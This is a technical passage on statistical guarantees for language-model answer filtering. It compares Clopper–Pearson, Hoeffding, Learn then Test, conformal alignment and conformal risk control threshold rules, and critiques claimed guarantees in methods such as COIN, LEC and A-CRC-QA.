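where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of m. Statistical software gives the solution directly as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters w + 1 and m − w. When there are no errors, it simplifies to 1 − δ^(1/m).

The *Hoeffding bound* adds a margin to the observed error rate:

w/m + √(log(1/δ) / (2m)).

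The Hoeffding bound is looser because its margin is the same whatever the error rate. An error rate near zero varies much less from sample to sample than one near 50%, so a margin wide enough for 50% is wider than necessary near zero.

The difference is large at strict targets. The next table shows how many accepted calibration answers each bound requires at δ = 5% when all of those answers are correct.

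| Error target | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 2% | 149 | 3,745 |
| 5% | 59 | 600 |
| 10% | 29 | 150 |
| 20% | 14 | 38 |

Halving the target roughly doubles the number of accepted answers needed for Clopper–Pearson and quadruples it for Hoeffding. The developer has to mark more questions than the table shows, because it counts only accepted answers. If a threshold accepts a tenth of the answers, the developer has to mark about 590 questions to get 59 accepted answers.

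The Clopper–Pearson bound is still tighter than the Hoeffding bound when some accepted answers are wrong. With 100 accepted answers and a 10% target, a threshold can pass with up to four errors under Clopper–Pearson. It cannot pass under Hoeffding, because that bound is 12.2% even with no errors. With 1,000 accepted answers and a 5% target, the limit is 38 errors under Clopper–Pearson and 11 under Hoeffding.

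Geifman and El-Yaniv use the binomial calculation and describe it as the tightest possible numerical bound in this setting. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) compared bounds on signal data and found that Clopper–Pearson gave higher coverage than Hoeffding while keeping the share of trials that missed the target within δ. When the threshold was based on the observed error rate alone, up to 73% of trials missed the target. Wang and colleagues offer the Hoeffding version of *COIN* because its formula takes less computation, but the saving rarely matters because a developer computes the bounds only when setting the threshold.

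### Why accepting more answers tightens the bound

Suppose two scores have an observed error rate of 3%, but one accepts 400 calibration answers and the other 200. The Clopper–Pearson bound is 4.8% for the first (12 errors in 400) and 5.8% for the second (6 errors in 200), so only the first meets a 5% target. With 200 accepted answers, the second would meet the target only if at most four were wrong.

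A score that separates right answers from wrong ones well therefore lets the system keep more answers at any given error rate. Accepting more answers also reduces the margin that the confidence bound adds for chance.

The size of the calibration set matters for the same reason. With unlimited calibration data, the previous section's model, which is right 70% of the time and has normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.85, could keep 45% of its right answers at a 5% error target. If the calibration counts match their expected values, a developer with 10,000 marked answers can keep about 40% of the right answers, and one with 2,000 can keep about 30%. With 1,000, no threshold passes on the expected counts, so the system returns answers only if the calibration set happens to look better than average.

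### The problem of many looks

Each bound is below the true error rate with probability at most δ, but only for a threshold chosen in advance. If a developer tries many thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes, the probability that its bound is below the true error rate can exceed δ.

Suppose the error rate among accepted answers is just above 5% at every threshold, so no threshold meets a 5% target. With an allowed failure probability of δ = 5%, a threshold can first pass at 59 accepted answers, and only if all of them are right. The probability of this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485, which uses up almost all of δ.

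A calibration set that fails at 59 accepted answers can next pass at 93, where the bound allows one error. This happens when the set has one error among the first 59 answers and none among the next 34, and it adds 0.0263 to the probability that at least one threshold passes. At 124 accepted answers the bound allows two errors, which adds another 0.0178. The probability is then 9.3%, nearly twice the allowance, and testing more thresholds raises it further.

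The problem remains even if the true error rate rises steadily with the threshold. Thresholds slightly above the largest one that truly meets the error bound each have some chance of passing, and a search for the largest passing threshold will pick one of them if any of them passes.

#### Testing in a fixed order

One remedy is to list the thresholds in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, and test them in that order. Each test uses the full δ. The search stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

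The probability that the search returns a threshold whose true error rate is above α is at most δ. To return one, the search must pass the test at the first such threshold on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves this result and shows that it does not require the error rate to rise with the threshold.

The weakness is that one early failure ends the search. The strictest thresholds accept the fewest answers, so a single error can make them fail. If the first threshold accepts 59 answers and its true error rate is 1%, the probability of at least one error is still 45%. Starting at a threshold that accepts about 200 answers, where four errors are allowed, reduces the probability of failure to 5% at the same true rate. But the developer then cannot use any stricter threshold.

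*I-CALM* (2026), a method for making language models abstain, uses several starting points chosen in advance. Each starts a separate search, and a failure in one does not stop the others. With L starting points, every test uses δ/L instead of δ. For five starting points and δ = 5%, each test uses 1%, so a threshold with no errors needs 90 accepted answers to pass at a 5% target.

#### Dividing the failure allowance

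The other common remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*. With G candidate thresholds, the developer tests each at δ/G. The probability that any bad threshold passes is then at most G × δ/G = δ, so the developer can keep the largest threshold that passes, even if stricter ones failed.

The correction requires fewer extra answers than one might expect. The table shows how many accepted answers, all correct, a threshold needs to meet a 5% error target when δ = 5%.

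| Thresholds tested | Allowance for each | Accepted answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 117 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 149 |
| 315 | 0.016% | 171 |
| 5,000 | 0.001% | 225 |

The row for 315 corresponds to *ShiftGuard*, which tried five scores with 21 thresholds each under three budgets. Its two error targets needed no further division because both use the same upper bounds.

The correction also reduces the number of errors allowed in larger samples. With 400 accepted answers and 20 candidate thresholds, the limit falls from 12 errors to 8. A fixed-order search would still allow 12 if every earlier threshold passed. A fixed-order search is therefore better when the developer has a good idea of where to start, but the correction is safer when the strictest thresholds may fail.

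Geifman and El-Yaniv limit the number of tests with a binary search. They sort the calibration examples by score and test the threshold in the middle. If it passes, they try a looser one, and if it fails, a stricter one, halving the remaining range each time. About 5,000 examples take 13 tests, so each test uses δ/13. On CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.1%, the method could guarantee a 1% error rate while accepting 78% of the images.

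Their proof treats each tested threshold as if it had been chosen in advance, although the result of each test determines which threshold is tested next. Dividing δ by the total number of candidate thresholds avoids this problem. With 5,000 candidates and δ = 5%, this raises the number of error-free answers needed for a 5% target from 109 to 225.

A related problem arises when developers use the calibration scores as candidate thresholds, because the candidates then depend on the calibration data. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), a study of systems that check a model's written reasoning, proves that the corrected bound still holds for continuous scores if the developer excludes the answer exactly at the threshold from the count. The bound also holds with that answer included if it is at least as likely to be wrong as the accepted answers ranked ahead of it, as one would expect from a sensible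 score.

#### Learn then Test

*Learn Then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of threshold as testing many hypotheses. For each threshold, the hypothesis to reject is that the true error rate is above α. The *p-value* is the probability of seeing w or fewer errors among m accepted answers if the true error rate were exactly α. With α = 5%, the p-value is 0.124 for 6 errors in 200 answers and 0.036 for 12 errors in 400. A single test with δ = 5% would reject the hypothesis only in the second case, which agrees with the Clopper–Pearson bounds.

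The developer can then use any procedure that keeps the probability of one or more false rejections at or below δ, such as testing in a fixed order or the Bonferroni correction. Among the thresholds that pass, the developer chooses the loosest. Angelopoulos and colleagues designed the framework to work with any model, without retraining, and with any unknown data distribution, and applied it to tasks such as detecting objects in images. A developer could also use it to choose several settings at once, such as a threshold and the number of sampled answers, as long as the list of combinations is fixed beforehand.

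*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration* compared Learn then Test, using 20 preset thresholds tested at δ/20 each, with a method that bounds the error rate only on average over calibration sets. Learn then Test's guarantee applies to the particular threshold in use. Even with this guarantee and the correction for testing 20 thresholds, it kept more answers in 51 of 60 cases (12 pairs of dataset and model at five error targets each), the same number in three and fewer in six.

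### Which rule COIN uses

In *COIN*, Wang and colleagues use the largest threshold for which the bound is at most α at that threshold and every stricter one. This is equivalent to testing thresholds from strictest to loosest and stopping at the first failure, which is why they say no correction for multiple testing is needed.

With a continuous score, this rule cannot start at the strictest threshold, because that threshold accepts only one answer. Even if that answer is right, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate is 95%, so the search would fail immediately at any ordinary target. Discrete semantic entropy can avoid this because many answers tie at zero, and a threshold of zero accepts them all.

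The paper's practical instructions are to take the largest threshold whose bound is at most α, without the condition on stricter thresholds. Its multiple-choice experiments used a continuous score and still kept most right answers, so they must have used either a later starting point or this looser rule. If they used the looser rule, the stated guarantee does not follow from the proof, because the rule does not correct for checking many thresholds.

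Other papers state the looser rule explicitly. In *SafeGround*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2026) set a threshold for models that find the right place to click on a screen. They keep the largest threshold whose Clopper–Pearson bound passes, without requiring the stricter ones to pass too, yet they claim the full 1 − δ guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) selects the threshold in the same way. (It uses "power" for coverage, the share of all answers accepted.) *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) also uses this rule but claims no finite-sample guarantee, because each of its bounds is valid only for a single threshold.

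*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) shows that getting the same threshold from the looser rule and a fixed-order search gives only limited assurance that the threshold is safe. The probability that the two searches agree and the threshold also misses the target is bounded, but among the cases in which they agree, the share of misses can be higher than δ. It is simpler to fix a short list of thresholds beforehand and apply the correction.

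### What COIN's tests found

Wang and colleagues (AAAI 2026) tested *COIN* on 10,956 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 218 questions about images from MMVet. Five open language models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Vicuna families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, answered the text questions. The default uncertainty score was predictive entropy for CommonsenseQA and semantic entropy, computed from ten samples per question, for TriviaQA. They counted a TriviaQA answer as correct if a sentence-similarity model rated its similarity to the reference answer above 0.7. This criterion may accept a wrong answer that differs from the reference in only one detail, such as a year.

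The researchers randomly split each dataset into calibration and test halves 100 times and set δ to 5%. The average test error rate stayed below the target for both bounds, and Clopper–Pearson came closer to it. With Qwen2.5 14B and a 15% target, Clopper–Pearson gave average test error rates of 14.2% on CommonsenseQA and 12.6% on TriviaQA.

These averages do not fully test the guarantee that at most 5% of calibration sets lead to a threshold with an error rate above the target. The average error rate can be below the target even when far more than 5% of sets miss it. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* recommends reporting the share of splits that miss the target, with an uncertainty interval.

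*COIN* kept many more right answers than conformal alignment, which trains a separate predictor of correctness. With Qwen2.5 14B on CommonsenseQA and a 15% error target, *COIN* kept 85% of the right answers and conformal alignment kept 49%. At a 19% target, *COIN* kept every right answer, but the model's error rate without a filter was only about 16.5%, so keeping all its answers would have met the target anyway. On TriviaQA, *COIN*'s advantage was as large as 40 percentage points.

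#### Why the looser bound sometimes had more power

On CommonsenseQA, the Hoeffding version generally had more power than the Clopper–Pearson version. With Vicuna 13B and a 25% target, power was 0.92 for Hoeffding, 0.79 for Clopper–Pearson, and 0.48 for conformal alignment. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a different bound can improve power.

The Hoeffding bound is always at least as high as the Clopper–Pearson bound for the same counts and δ. Any threshold that passes with Hoeffding also passes with Clopper–Pearson, so under the same selection rule, the Clopper–Pearson version accepts every answer the Hoeffding version accepts, and possibly more.

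The reversal comes from how the paper calculates power. If the error rate on the test half exceeds the target, the power for that split counts as zero, however many right answers the system kept. The Clopper–Pearson threshold allows an error rate closer to the target, so more of its splits count as zero. For example, a method that keeps 95% of right answers but exceeds the target in 17% of splits has a recorded power of 0.95 × 0.83, or 0.79, compared with 0.92 for a method that keeps 92% and never exceeds the target.

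Such misses can be common even when the bound is valid, because the test error rate also varies by chance. Suppose each half contains 4,000 accepted answers and the target is 25%. The observed calibration error rate is about 1.1 percentage points below the target at the Clopper–Pearson threshold and 1.9 points below it at the Hoeffding threshold. The difference between the two halves' error rates has a standard deviation of almost one point. Under a normal approximation, the test error rate exceeds the target in about 12% of splits for Clopper–Pearson and 2% for Hoeffding. The gap between these figures is close to the gap in the published powers.

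The same scoring rule may also exaggerate *COIN*'s advantage over conformal alignment. Conformal alignment guarantees only that the share of wrong answers stays below the target on average, so many individual splits can exceed the target without violating the guarantee. The rule assigns each of those splits zero power. Reporting the share of right answers kept and the share of splits that miss the target as separate figures would show how much of the advantage comes from the scoring rule.

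### Using fewer marked answers

Wang and colleagues also reduced the calibration set to a tenth of the data, which left 200 marked answers for TriviaQA. With Qwen2.5 14B and a 15% target, the average test error rate fell from 12.6% to 10.2%. A smaller calibration set increases the margin for chance, which lowers the threshold and makes the system withhold more answers.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, try to get more from a limited number of human marks. They count an answer as right if it entails the reference answer. One version of their method, *SGen*, applies Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure to answers that people have marked this way. A semi-supervised version also uses unmarked answers, which an entailment model marks provisionally, and adjusts the error bound for that model's possible mistakes. It can choose between the sequence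 probability and an agreement score, or require an answer to pass a threshold on both. With an error target of 25%, a failure allowance of 2% and 10,000 unmarked answers, it kept 73% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to real Google searches and 32% of those from Alpaca 7B, a small open model. Its error rates on test questions were 16% and 7%, well below the target. The fully supervised version kept 75% and 30%, but used a third more human marks. They acknowledge that the method may need a tighter bound, especially for Alpaca. A tighter bound would let the system return more answers at the same target.

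## Setting the threshold by bounding the average error

A confidence bound protects a developer against a misleading calibration set, but it also means the system keeps fewer answers. With 100 accepted calibration answers and a 10% target, the Clopper–Pearson bound allows only four errors. Several methods drop this protection and guarantee only that an error rate, averaged over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, stays at or below the target.

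The average error can meet the target even when many individual thresholds miss it. Suppose 100 developers each draw a calibration set and aim for an error rate of 10% among accepted answers. If 80 of them get a threshold with a 9% error rate and the other 20 get one with 14%, the average is exactly 10%, although a fifth of the developers have missed the target. Bounding the average may be acceptable to a company that resets its thresholds every week and cares about the total number of errors, but it is a poor fit for a hospital that sets one threshold and uses it for a year.

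The average error also depends on how much weight each calibration set gets. Suppose half of all calibration sets lead to a threshold with 60% coverage and 8% errors among the returned answers, and the other half lead to one with 20% coverage and 16% errors. The plain average of the two error rates is 12%. But the first threshold returns three times as many answers as the second, so 10% of all returned answers are wrong.

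### Conformal alignment

Conformal alignment, which Gui, Jin and Ren introduced in 2024, bounds the false discovery rate in a batch of new answers. The developer trains a predictor of correctness on one part of the marked answers and keeps the rest as the calibration set. The predictor can take several uncertainty scores as inputs, and its estimate of how likely an answer is to be wrong then serves as a single uncertainty score.

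For a new answer with score s, the method computes a *conformal p-value*:

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers with a score of s or lower) / (n + 1),

where n counts all the calibration answers, right and wrong. A small p-value means that few wrong calibration answers scored as low as the new one.

The probability that a new answer is wrong and has a p-value of u or less is at most u. A wrong new answer can have a p-value of u or less only if it is among the u(n + 1) lowest-scored wrong answers in the set formed by the n calibration answers and the new one. Because the data are exchangeable, the new answer is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 answers in that set, so the probability that it is one of these lowest-scored wrong answers is at most u. The bound holds no matter how poor the predictor is.

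The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* then decides which answers in a batch of m to accept. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m. The system accepts the k answers with the smallest p-values.

The ten marked answers from the first section can serve as a small calibration set, in which the wrong answers have scores of 0.11, 0.55 and 0.90. The table shows the procedure applied to five new answers with a 20% target.

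| Score of new answer | Wrong calibration answers at or below it | p-value | Limit, αk/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 1/11 = 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.07 | 0 | 1/11 = 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1/11 = 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 2/11 = 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 3/11 = 0.27 | 0.20 |

The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the system accepts the first three answers, even though the first two p-values are above their own limits.

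Whether the system accepts an answer therefore depends on the other answers in the batch. If the batch contained only the answers with scores of 0.04, 0.35 and 0.60, the limits would be 0.07, 0.13 and 0.20, and the system would accept none of the three answers. A developer whose users ask one question at a time has to decide what counts as a batch.

The procedure is equivalent to choosing the largest threshold t at which

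[m / (n + 1)] × (1 + w(t)) / k(t) ≤ α,

where w(t) is the number of wrong calibration answers at or below t and k(t) is the number of new answers at or below it. The calibration set supplies an estimate of how many wrong answers the batch contains below the threshold, and dividing by k(t) turns this into an estimated error rate.

When a batch contains one answer, the system accepts it if its p-value is at most α. The false discovery rate is then the probability that the system returns an answer and the answer is wrong.

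### Conformal risk control

The rule for a batch of one is also a case of *conformal risk control*, a general method for bounding an average loss. The standard version requires a loss that can only move in one direction as the threshold changes. For a loss between 0 and 1 that never falls as the threshold rises, the developer takes the largest threshold t at which

(L₁(t) + L₂(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

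where Lᵢ(t) is the loss on calibration question i. The average loss on a new question is then at most α.

Suppose the loss is 1 when the system returns a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. On the ten marked answers, a 20% target allows one wrong accepted answer, since (1 + 1)/11 is 18%. The threshold can be anywhere below 0.55, and the system accepts seven of the ten. The method guarantees that at most 20% of all questions, including those on which the system abstains, get a wrong answer. If the system also accepts 70% of its answers to new questions, up to 29% of those accepted answers can be wrong under this guarantee.

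If someone had also marked the new answer, the developer could choose a threshold from all n + 1 answers that keeps their total loss to at most α(n + 1). Because this choice would treat all the answers alike, the new answer's average loss would be at most α. The developer cannot compute this threshold without that mark, but the extra 1 in the formula counts the new answer's loss as the largest possible, so the threshold the developer actually uses is never higher. A lower threshold cannot increase the loss, so the average loss is still at most α.

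This second step fails for the error rate among accepted answers. In the ten-answer example, lowering the threshold from 0.45 to 0.12 raises that rate from 14% to 33%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) notes that the guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly for losses that can either rise or fall as the threshold drops.

### The LEC rule

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, try to bound the accepted error rate itself on average. Their rule accepts the k calibration answers with the lowest scores if

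number of errors among them − αk ≤ −1,

and sets the threshold at the largest k that passes. With 100 accepted answers and a 10% target, it allows nine errors, because 9 − 10 = −1. If there are no errors, a threshold needs only 10 accepted answers to pass at a 10% target and 20 at a 5% target, compared with 29 and 59 for Clopper–Pearson.

The condition is the same as (1 + errors)/k ≤ α. This closely resembles the conformal alignment formula, except that k counts accepted calibration answers instead of accepted new ones. LEC therefore needs no batch of new questions and gives a fixed threshold that the system can apply to one question at a time.

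Wang and colleagues compared the rule with confidence bounds on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, which they split randomly into calibration and test halves 500 times. The score was semantic entropy from ten samples, and an answer counted as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6. For Qwen2.5 14B, the average power was:

| Error target | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson | LEC |
|---|---|---|---|
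| 5% | no threshold passed | 62% | 72% |
| 10% | 97% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gain is substantial at the strict target and disappears once the model can meet the target with almost no filtering.

LEC kept more answers because its error rates were closer to the target. With Qwen2.5 3B and a 10% target, LEC's error rate on the test halves averaged 9.9%, compared with 8.8% for Clopper–Pearson. Wang and colleagues describe the confidence bounds as overly conservative. But when the average is only 0.1 percentage points below the target, ordinary variation will put many individual splits above it.

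#### Routing between two models

The same rule can set thresholds for a system of two models. The first model answers, and the system returns the answer if its score is at or below the first threshold. Otherwise a second model answers, and the system returns that answer if it passes a second threshold. The system abstains if neither answer is accepted. The developer searches for the pair of thresholds that accepts the most answers, provided that the accepted answers from both models, taken together, meet the LEC condition.

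Setting each threshold separately failed in tests on CommonsenseQA, where error rates for the whole system exceeded the target. A likely reason is that the second model receives only questions on which the first was unsure. These tend to be harder than the full calibration set, so a threshold that keeps errors low enough on the full set may be too loose for them.

At a 5% target, Qwen2.5 3B alone answered 20.3% of the questions. A system that passed Qwen's uncertain questions to Llama 3.1 8B answered 33.9%, but Llama alone answered 33.4%. The combined system returned 1,610 correct answers on average, compared with 1,579 for Llama alone. It probably also needed more computation, because every question went through the smaller model and 83% also went through the larger one. If computation grows in proportion to model size, the combined system needed about 20% more than running Llama on every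 question.

Routing helped more when neither model was clearly better. At a 10% target, the smaller model alone returned 2,569 correct answers, Llama 2,357, and the combination 2,663. A developer should compare a routed system with each of its models, not only the first.

### Why LEC's theorem is false

Wang and colleagues state that an accepted answer is wrong with probability at most α if the calibration and test data are exchangeable. A simple case contradicts the published theorem, whose only other condition excludes rules that never accept an answer.

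Suppose the score carries no information and every answer is wrong with probability 20%, independently of the others. The target is 10% and the calibration set has ten answers. If all ten are right, which happens with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, the rule passes at k = 10. It then accepts every new answer, because even the highest calibration score has passed. If any of the ten is wrong, no threshold passes and the system abstains. Any answer the system returns is therefore wrong with probability 20%, twice the target.

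The proof's mistake is a step that holds for a fixed threshold but not for one chosen from the calibration data. For each question, the proof defines a quantity that is 1 − α if the system accepts a wrong answer, −α if it accepts a right one and 0 if it abstains. The accepted error rate is at most α when the average of this quantity is zero or less. The proof then sets the average for the new question equal to the average over all n + 1 questions. Exchangeability justifies this step for a fixed threshold, but LEC chooses a threshold at which the calibration answers did well, and the new answer plays no part in that choice.

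In the example, the new question's average is 0.107 × (0.2 − 0.1), or +0.011. The other side of the equation is 0.107 × (−1 + 0.1)/11, or −0.009, so the two sides have opposite signs. The proof for two models uses the same step, and searching over pairs of thresholds creates many more chances for a pair to look good by luck.

No proof could establish the theorem, because no rule that sometimes returns answers can keep the probability of error given acceptance below the target for every exchangeable source of data. Any set of calibration marks, however encouraging, can occur by chance when the score is useless. If a rule accepts answers after seeing some set of marks, then with a useless score its accepted answers will be wrong at the model's overall error rate, which may be above the target.

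The other methods' guarantees avoid this problem because they allow for rare bad luck. In the same example, a Clopper–Pearson bound with a 5% failure allowance needs at least 29 right answers in a row before it can start accepting answers, and the probability of such a run is about 0.15%. Accepted answers would still be wrong 20% of the time, but the guarantee permits this for a small share of calibration sets. The false discovery rate counts abstention as zero, so it is about 2% (0.107 × 20%) for LEC's rule in the ten-answer case.

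With thousands of calibration answers and the same useless score, the chance that some threshold passes LEC's test rises to about 16%. But the passing thresholds usually accept only a few dozen calibration answers, so the system returns very few answers. LEC's rule is therefore most likely to mislead a developer when coverage is low or the calibration set is small.

### How far the average can exceed the target

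Angelopoulos studies a rule that accepts as many answers as possible while keeping the observed error rate at or below α. The rule is almost identical to LEC's, except that it doesn't add an extra error. He assigns a loss of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong answer and α to an abstention. If coverage is c and the error rate among accepted answers is R, the average loss is cR + (1 − c)α, which is at most α exactly when R is at most α.

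The average error can exceed the target, by an amount that depends on how much the threshold moves when the developer removes one calibration answer. The threshold moves a lot for the ten marked answers. With a 15% target, this rule accepts seven of them. It would accept two of the remaining nine if the developer removed answer 7, which is right, and eight if the developer instead removed answer 3, which is wrong.

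Let K be the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when any one answer is removed. Angelopoulos proves that the excess cost is at most

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × (average K) / (n + 1).

With 1,000 calibration answers, a 10% target and an average K of 3, this is about 0.5 percentage points. K should be small if the error rate crosses the target steeply and only once as the threshold rises. It can be large if the error rate stays close to the target over a wide range of thresholds, or returns to it after moving away.

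If the cost exceeds its limit by β, the accepted error rate exceeds its target by β/c, where c is the coverage, because only accepted answers can contribute to the cost. The published bound on accepted answers omits the division by c. With β at 0.6 percentage points, the accepted error rate could exceed the target by 1 point at 60% coverage and by 10 points at 6% coverage.

To estimate β, a developer can draw random samples with replacement from the calibration set and measure how much the loss changes in each sample when single answers are left out. Angelopoulos did this for an image classifier on ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a 90% accuracy target, and estimated β at 0.006. Over 100 random draws of the data, average accuracy among accepted images was just below 90% without a correction and slightly above 90% when he lowered the error target by the estimated β. Learn then Test,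 with a 10% failure allowance, was much more conservative. The corrected rule has good experimental support but no complete guarantee, because he has not proved that the estimate of β is reliable.

#### Bounds for a fixed list of thresholds

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, bound the excess without assuming stability. The developer fixes m candidate thresholds beforehand, and the calibration questions must be independent draws from one source. For losses between 0 and 1, the average loss exceeds the target by at most

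√(log(2m) / (2n)) + 1 / (2√(2n log(2m))).

They also revisit an artificial example that shows why the number of thresholds matters. One threshold has no loss, every other one has a true average loss of 20%, and the losses at different thresholds are independent. The rule picks the first threshold that passes. With a 10% target, 20 calibration questions and five bad thresholds, the average loss is 6%. With 20 bad thresholds it is 15%, because one of them is likely to pass by chance. Increasing the calibration set to 100 questions reduces it to about 1%. Real thresholds on one score share most of their accepted answers, so their measured losses tend to rise and fall together and the effect should be weaker.

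For 100 thresholds, the bound is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 calibration questions, 1.8 points with 10,000 and 0.6 points with 100,000. Using 200 thresholds instead of 100 makes little difference. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the worst-case excess for this kind of rule shrinks only in proportion to √(log(m)/n), so a better proof could improve the constants but not the rate.

These figures apply to the average loss, so a filter's developer again has to divide them by coverage. At a coverage of one third, 1.8 points becomes 5.3, which is more than a 5% target. Lowering the target in advance doesn't solve the problem either, because the theorem then requires at least one threshold that is certain to meet the lowered target, and abstaining on every question gives a loss of exactly α, which is above it.

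One solution is to require a minimum coverage as well. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, combine confidence bounds to limit the error rate among accepted answers and keep the probability of acceptance above a chosen minimum. This brings back the kind of confidence bound that average guarantees were meant to avoid. Their certificate lets the developer use the calibration data to choose thresholds from a finite list, and it treats the accepted error rate directly as a ratio.

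### A-CRC-QA and large-sample control

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, recognise that the standard proof of conformal risk control does not cover LEC's loss. For their method, A-CRC-QA, they claim control only as the calibration set grows without limit. In that limit, the error rate among accepted answers is at most α if the questions are independent draws from one source and coverage does not shrink towards zero. They warn against presenting this as a guarantee for any particular calibration set.

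The proof relies on the observed averages being close to the true ones at all thresholds at the same time, given enough data. This also applies to LEC's rule, so LEC has the same large-sample guarantee, although its published theorem for finite samples is false.

A-CRC-QA differs from LEC by requiring every stricter threshold to pass too. In terms of counts, a threshold that accepts k of n calibration answers passes if

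number of errors − αk ≤ −(1 − α)n/(n + 1),

and the method keeps the largest k for which this holds at k and at every smaller number of accepted answers. The aim is to reject thresholds that pass only because of a lucky run.

As written, the method has the same problem as *COIN*'s stated rule. With a continuous score, the search fails at the strictest threshold. For a 15% target and a large calibration set, the left side must be about −0.85 or lower, but one right answer lowers it only to −0.15. The search fails in the same way for any target below about 50%, unless enough right answers tie at the lowest score (six for a 15% target).

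Lin and Dong nevertheless report results for entropy over multiple-choice options, which rarely produces ties, so their experiments must have used a different set of thresholds from the one in the formula. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CoQA and on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, with 100 random splits and a 15% target. The averages for the two models were:

| Rule | CoQA: coverage | CoQA: splits above target | MedMCQA: coverage | MedMCQA: splits above target |
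|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate, no margin | 58.6% | 64.0% | 64.3% | 68.5% |
| LEC | 49.5% | 25.5% | 62.0% | 19.0% |
| A-CRC-QA | 46.2% | 12.5% | 58.7% | 8.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 39.1% | 2.5% | 51.4% | 1.5% |

As expected, the rules that leave a larger margin returned fewer answers and missed the target less often. LEC missed the target on between a fifth and a quarter of the splits, even though the average error rate was below 15% in every case.

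The exact figures are less convincing. Lin and Dong also tested LEC without the requirement on stricter thresholds. At a 15% target, that version should be almost the same as full LEC, because it needs only one fewer accepted answer for any given number of errors. Yet they report that it missed the target in 65% of splits on CoQA and 72% on MedMCQA, about three times as often as full LEC.

The results for different calibration sizes raise another doubt. With 1,000 calibration answers from CoQA, A-CRC-QA's error rate averaged 14.3% across splits, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If the rates were roughly normally distributed, about a third of the splits would exceed 15%, but the reported share is 13%. Developers should not rely on A-CRC-QA's apparent advantage over LEC until someone reproduces the experiment with the rule as written.

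### What each method guarantees

The table compares the guarantees for a threshold chosen from calibration data. "Average cost" is the average of the cost defined above, which is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and α for an abstention.

| Method | What it promises | Over what randomness | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson or Hoeffding bound, with a fixed test order or a Bonferroni correction | Accepted error rate at the chosen threshold is at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ | Draw of the calibration set | Independent questions from one source; thresholds fixed beforehand |
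| Conformal alignment | False discovery rate in a batch is at most α | Calibration set and batch together | Exchangeable questions; predictor trained on separate data |
| Conformal risk control, standard version | Probability that a question gets a wrong answer is at most α, counting abstentions as harmless | Calibration set and new question together | Exchangeable questions; loss that never falls as the threshold rises |
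| Conformal risk control with a stability bound (Angelopoulos) | Average cost is at most α + β | Calibration set and new question together | Exchangeable questions; no ties in score; a valid bound β on stability |
| Conformal risk control on a list of thresholds (Aldirawi and colleagues) | Average cost is at most α plus a term that shrinks as n grows | Calibration set and new question together | Independent questions from one source; m thresholds fixed beforehand |
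| LEC, as published | Accepted answer is wrong with probability at most α; false for finite samples | Calibration set and new question together | Claims to need only exchangeable questions |
| LEC and A-CRC-QA, large samples | Accepted answer is wrong with probability at most α in the limit | Calibration set and new question together | Independent questions from one source; growing calibration set; coverage that stays above zero |

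## Choosing a score from side-by-side tests

The share of right answers that a filter keeps depends on the score, the model, the questions, the correctness criterion and the threshold rule. Two papers tested Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA with the Clopper–Pearson bound and got very different results. In the *COIN* paper, Wang and colleagues used EigV as the score and kept 56% of the right answers at an 11% error target. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026) used semantic entropy with the same bound and kept 94% at a stricter 10% target in their preprint on the LEC rule, *A Linear Expectation Constraint for Selective Prediction and Routing with False-Discovery Control*.

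Someone comparing these two figures would choose semantic entropy, although *COIN* found that EigV had more power. The gap must come from other differences in the set-up. The *COIN* test counted an answer as right if its similarity to the reference was above 0.7, while the LEC test used 0.6. The *COIN* test also set its thresholds on 1,000 answers instead of 4,000, and recorded zero power for every split that missed the target. A test comparing two scores has to keep all of these the same.

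### How much of the power comes from the model

The LEC test used the same uncertainty score for all models on each dataset, so its results can be used to compare models. Eight open models answered 8,000 TriviaQA questions, with uncertainty measured by semantic entropy, and 10,000 multiple-choice CommonsenseQA questions, with uncertainty measured by predictive entropy. The next table gives the average power over 500 random splits.

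| Model | TriviaQA, 5% target | TriviaQA, 10% target | CommonsenseQA, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 60% | 26% |
| Vicuna 7B | no threshold passed | 65% | no threshold passed |
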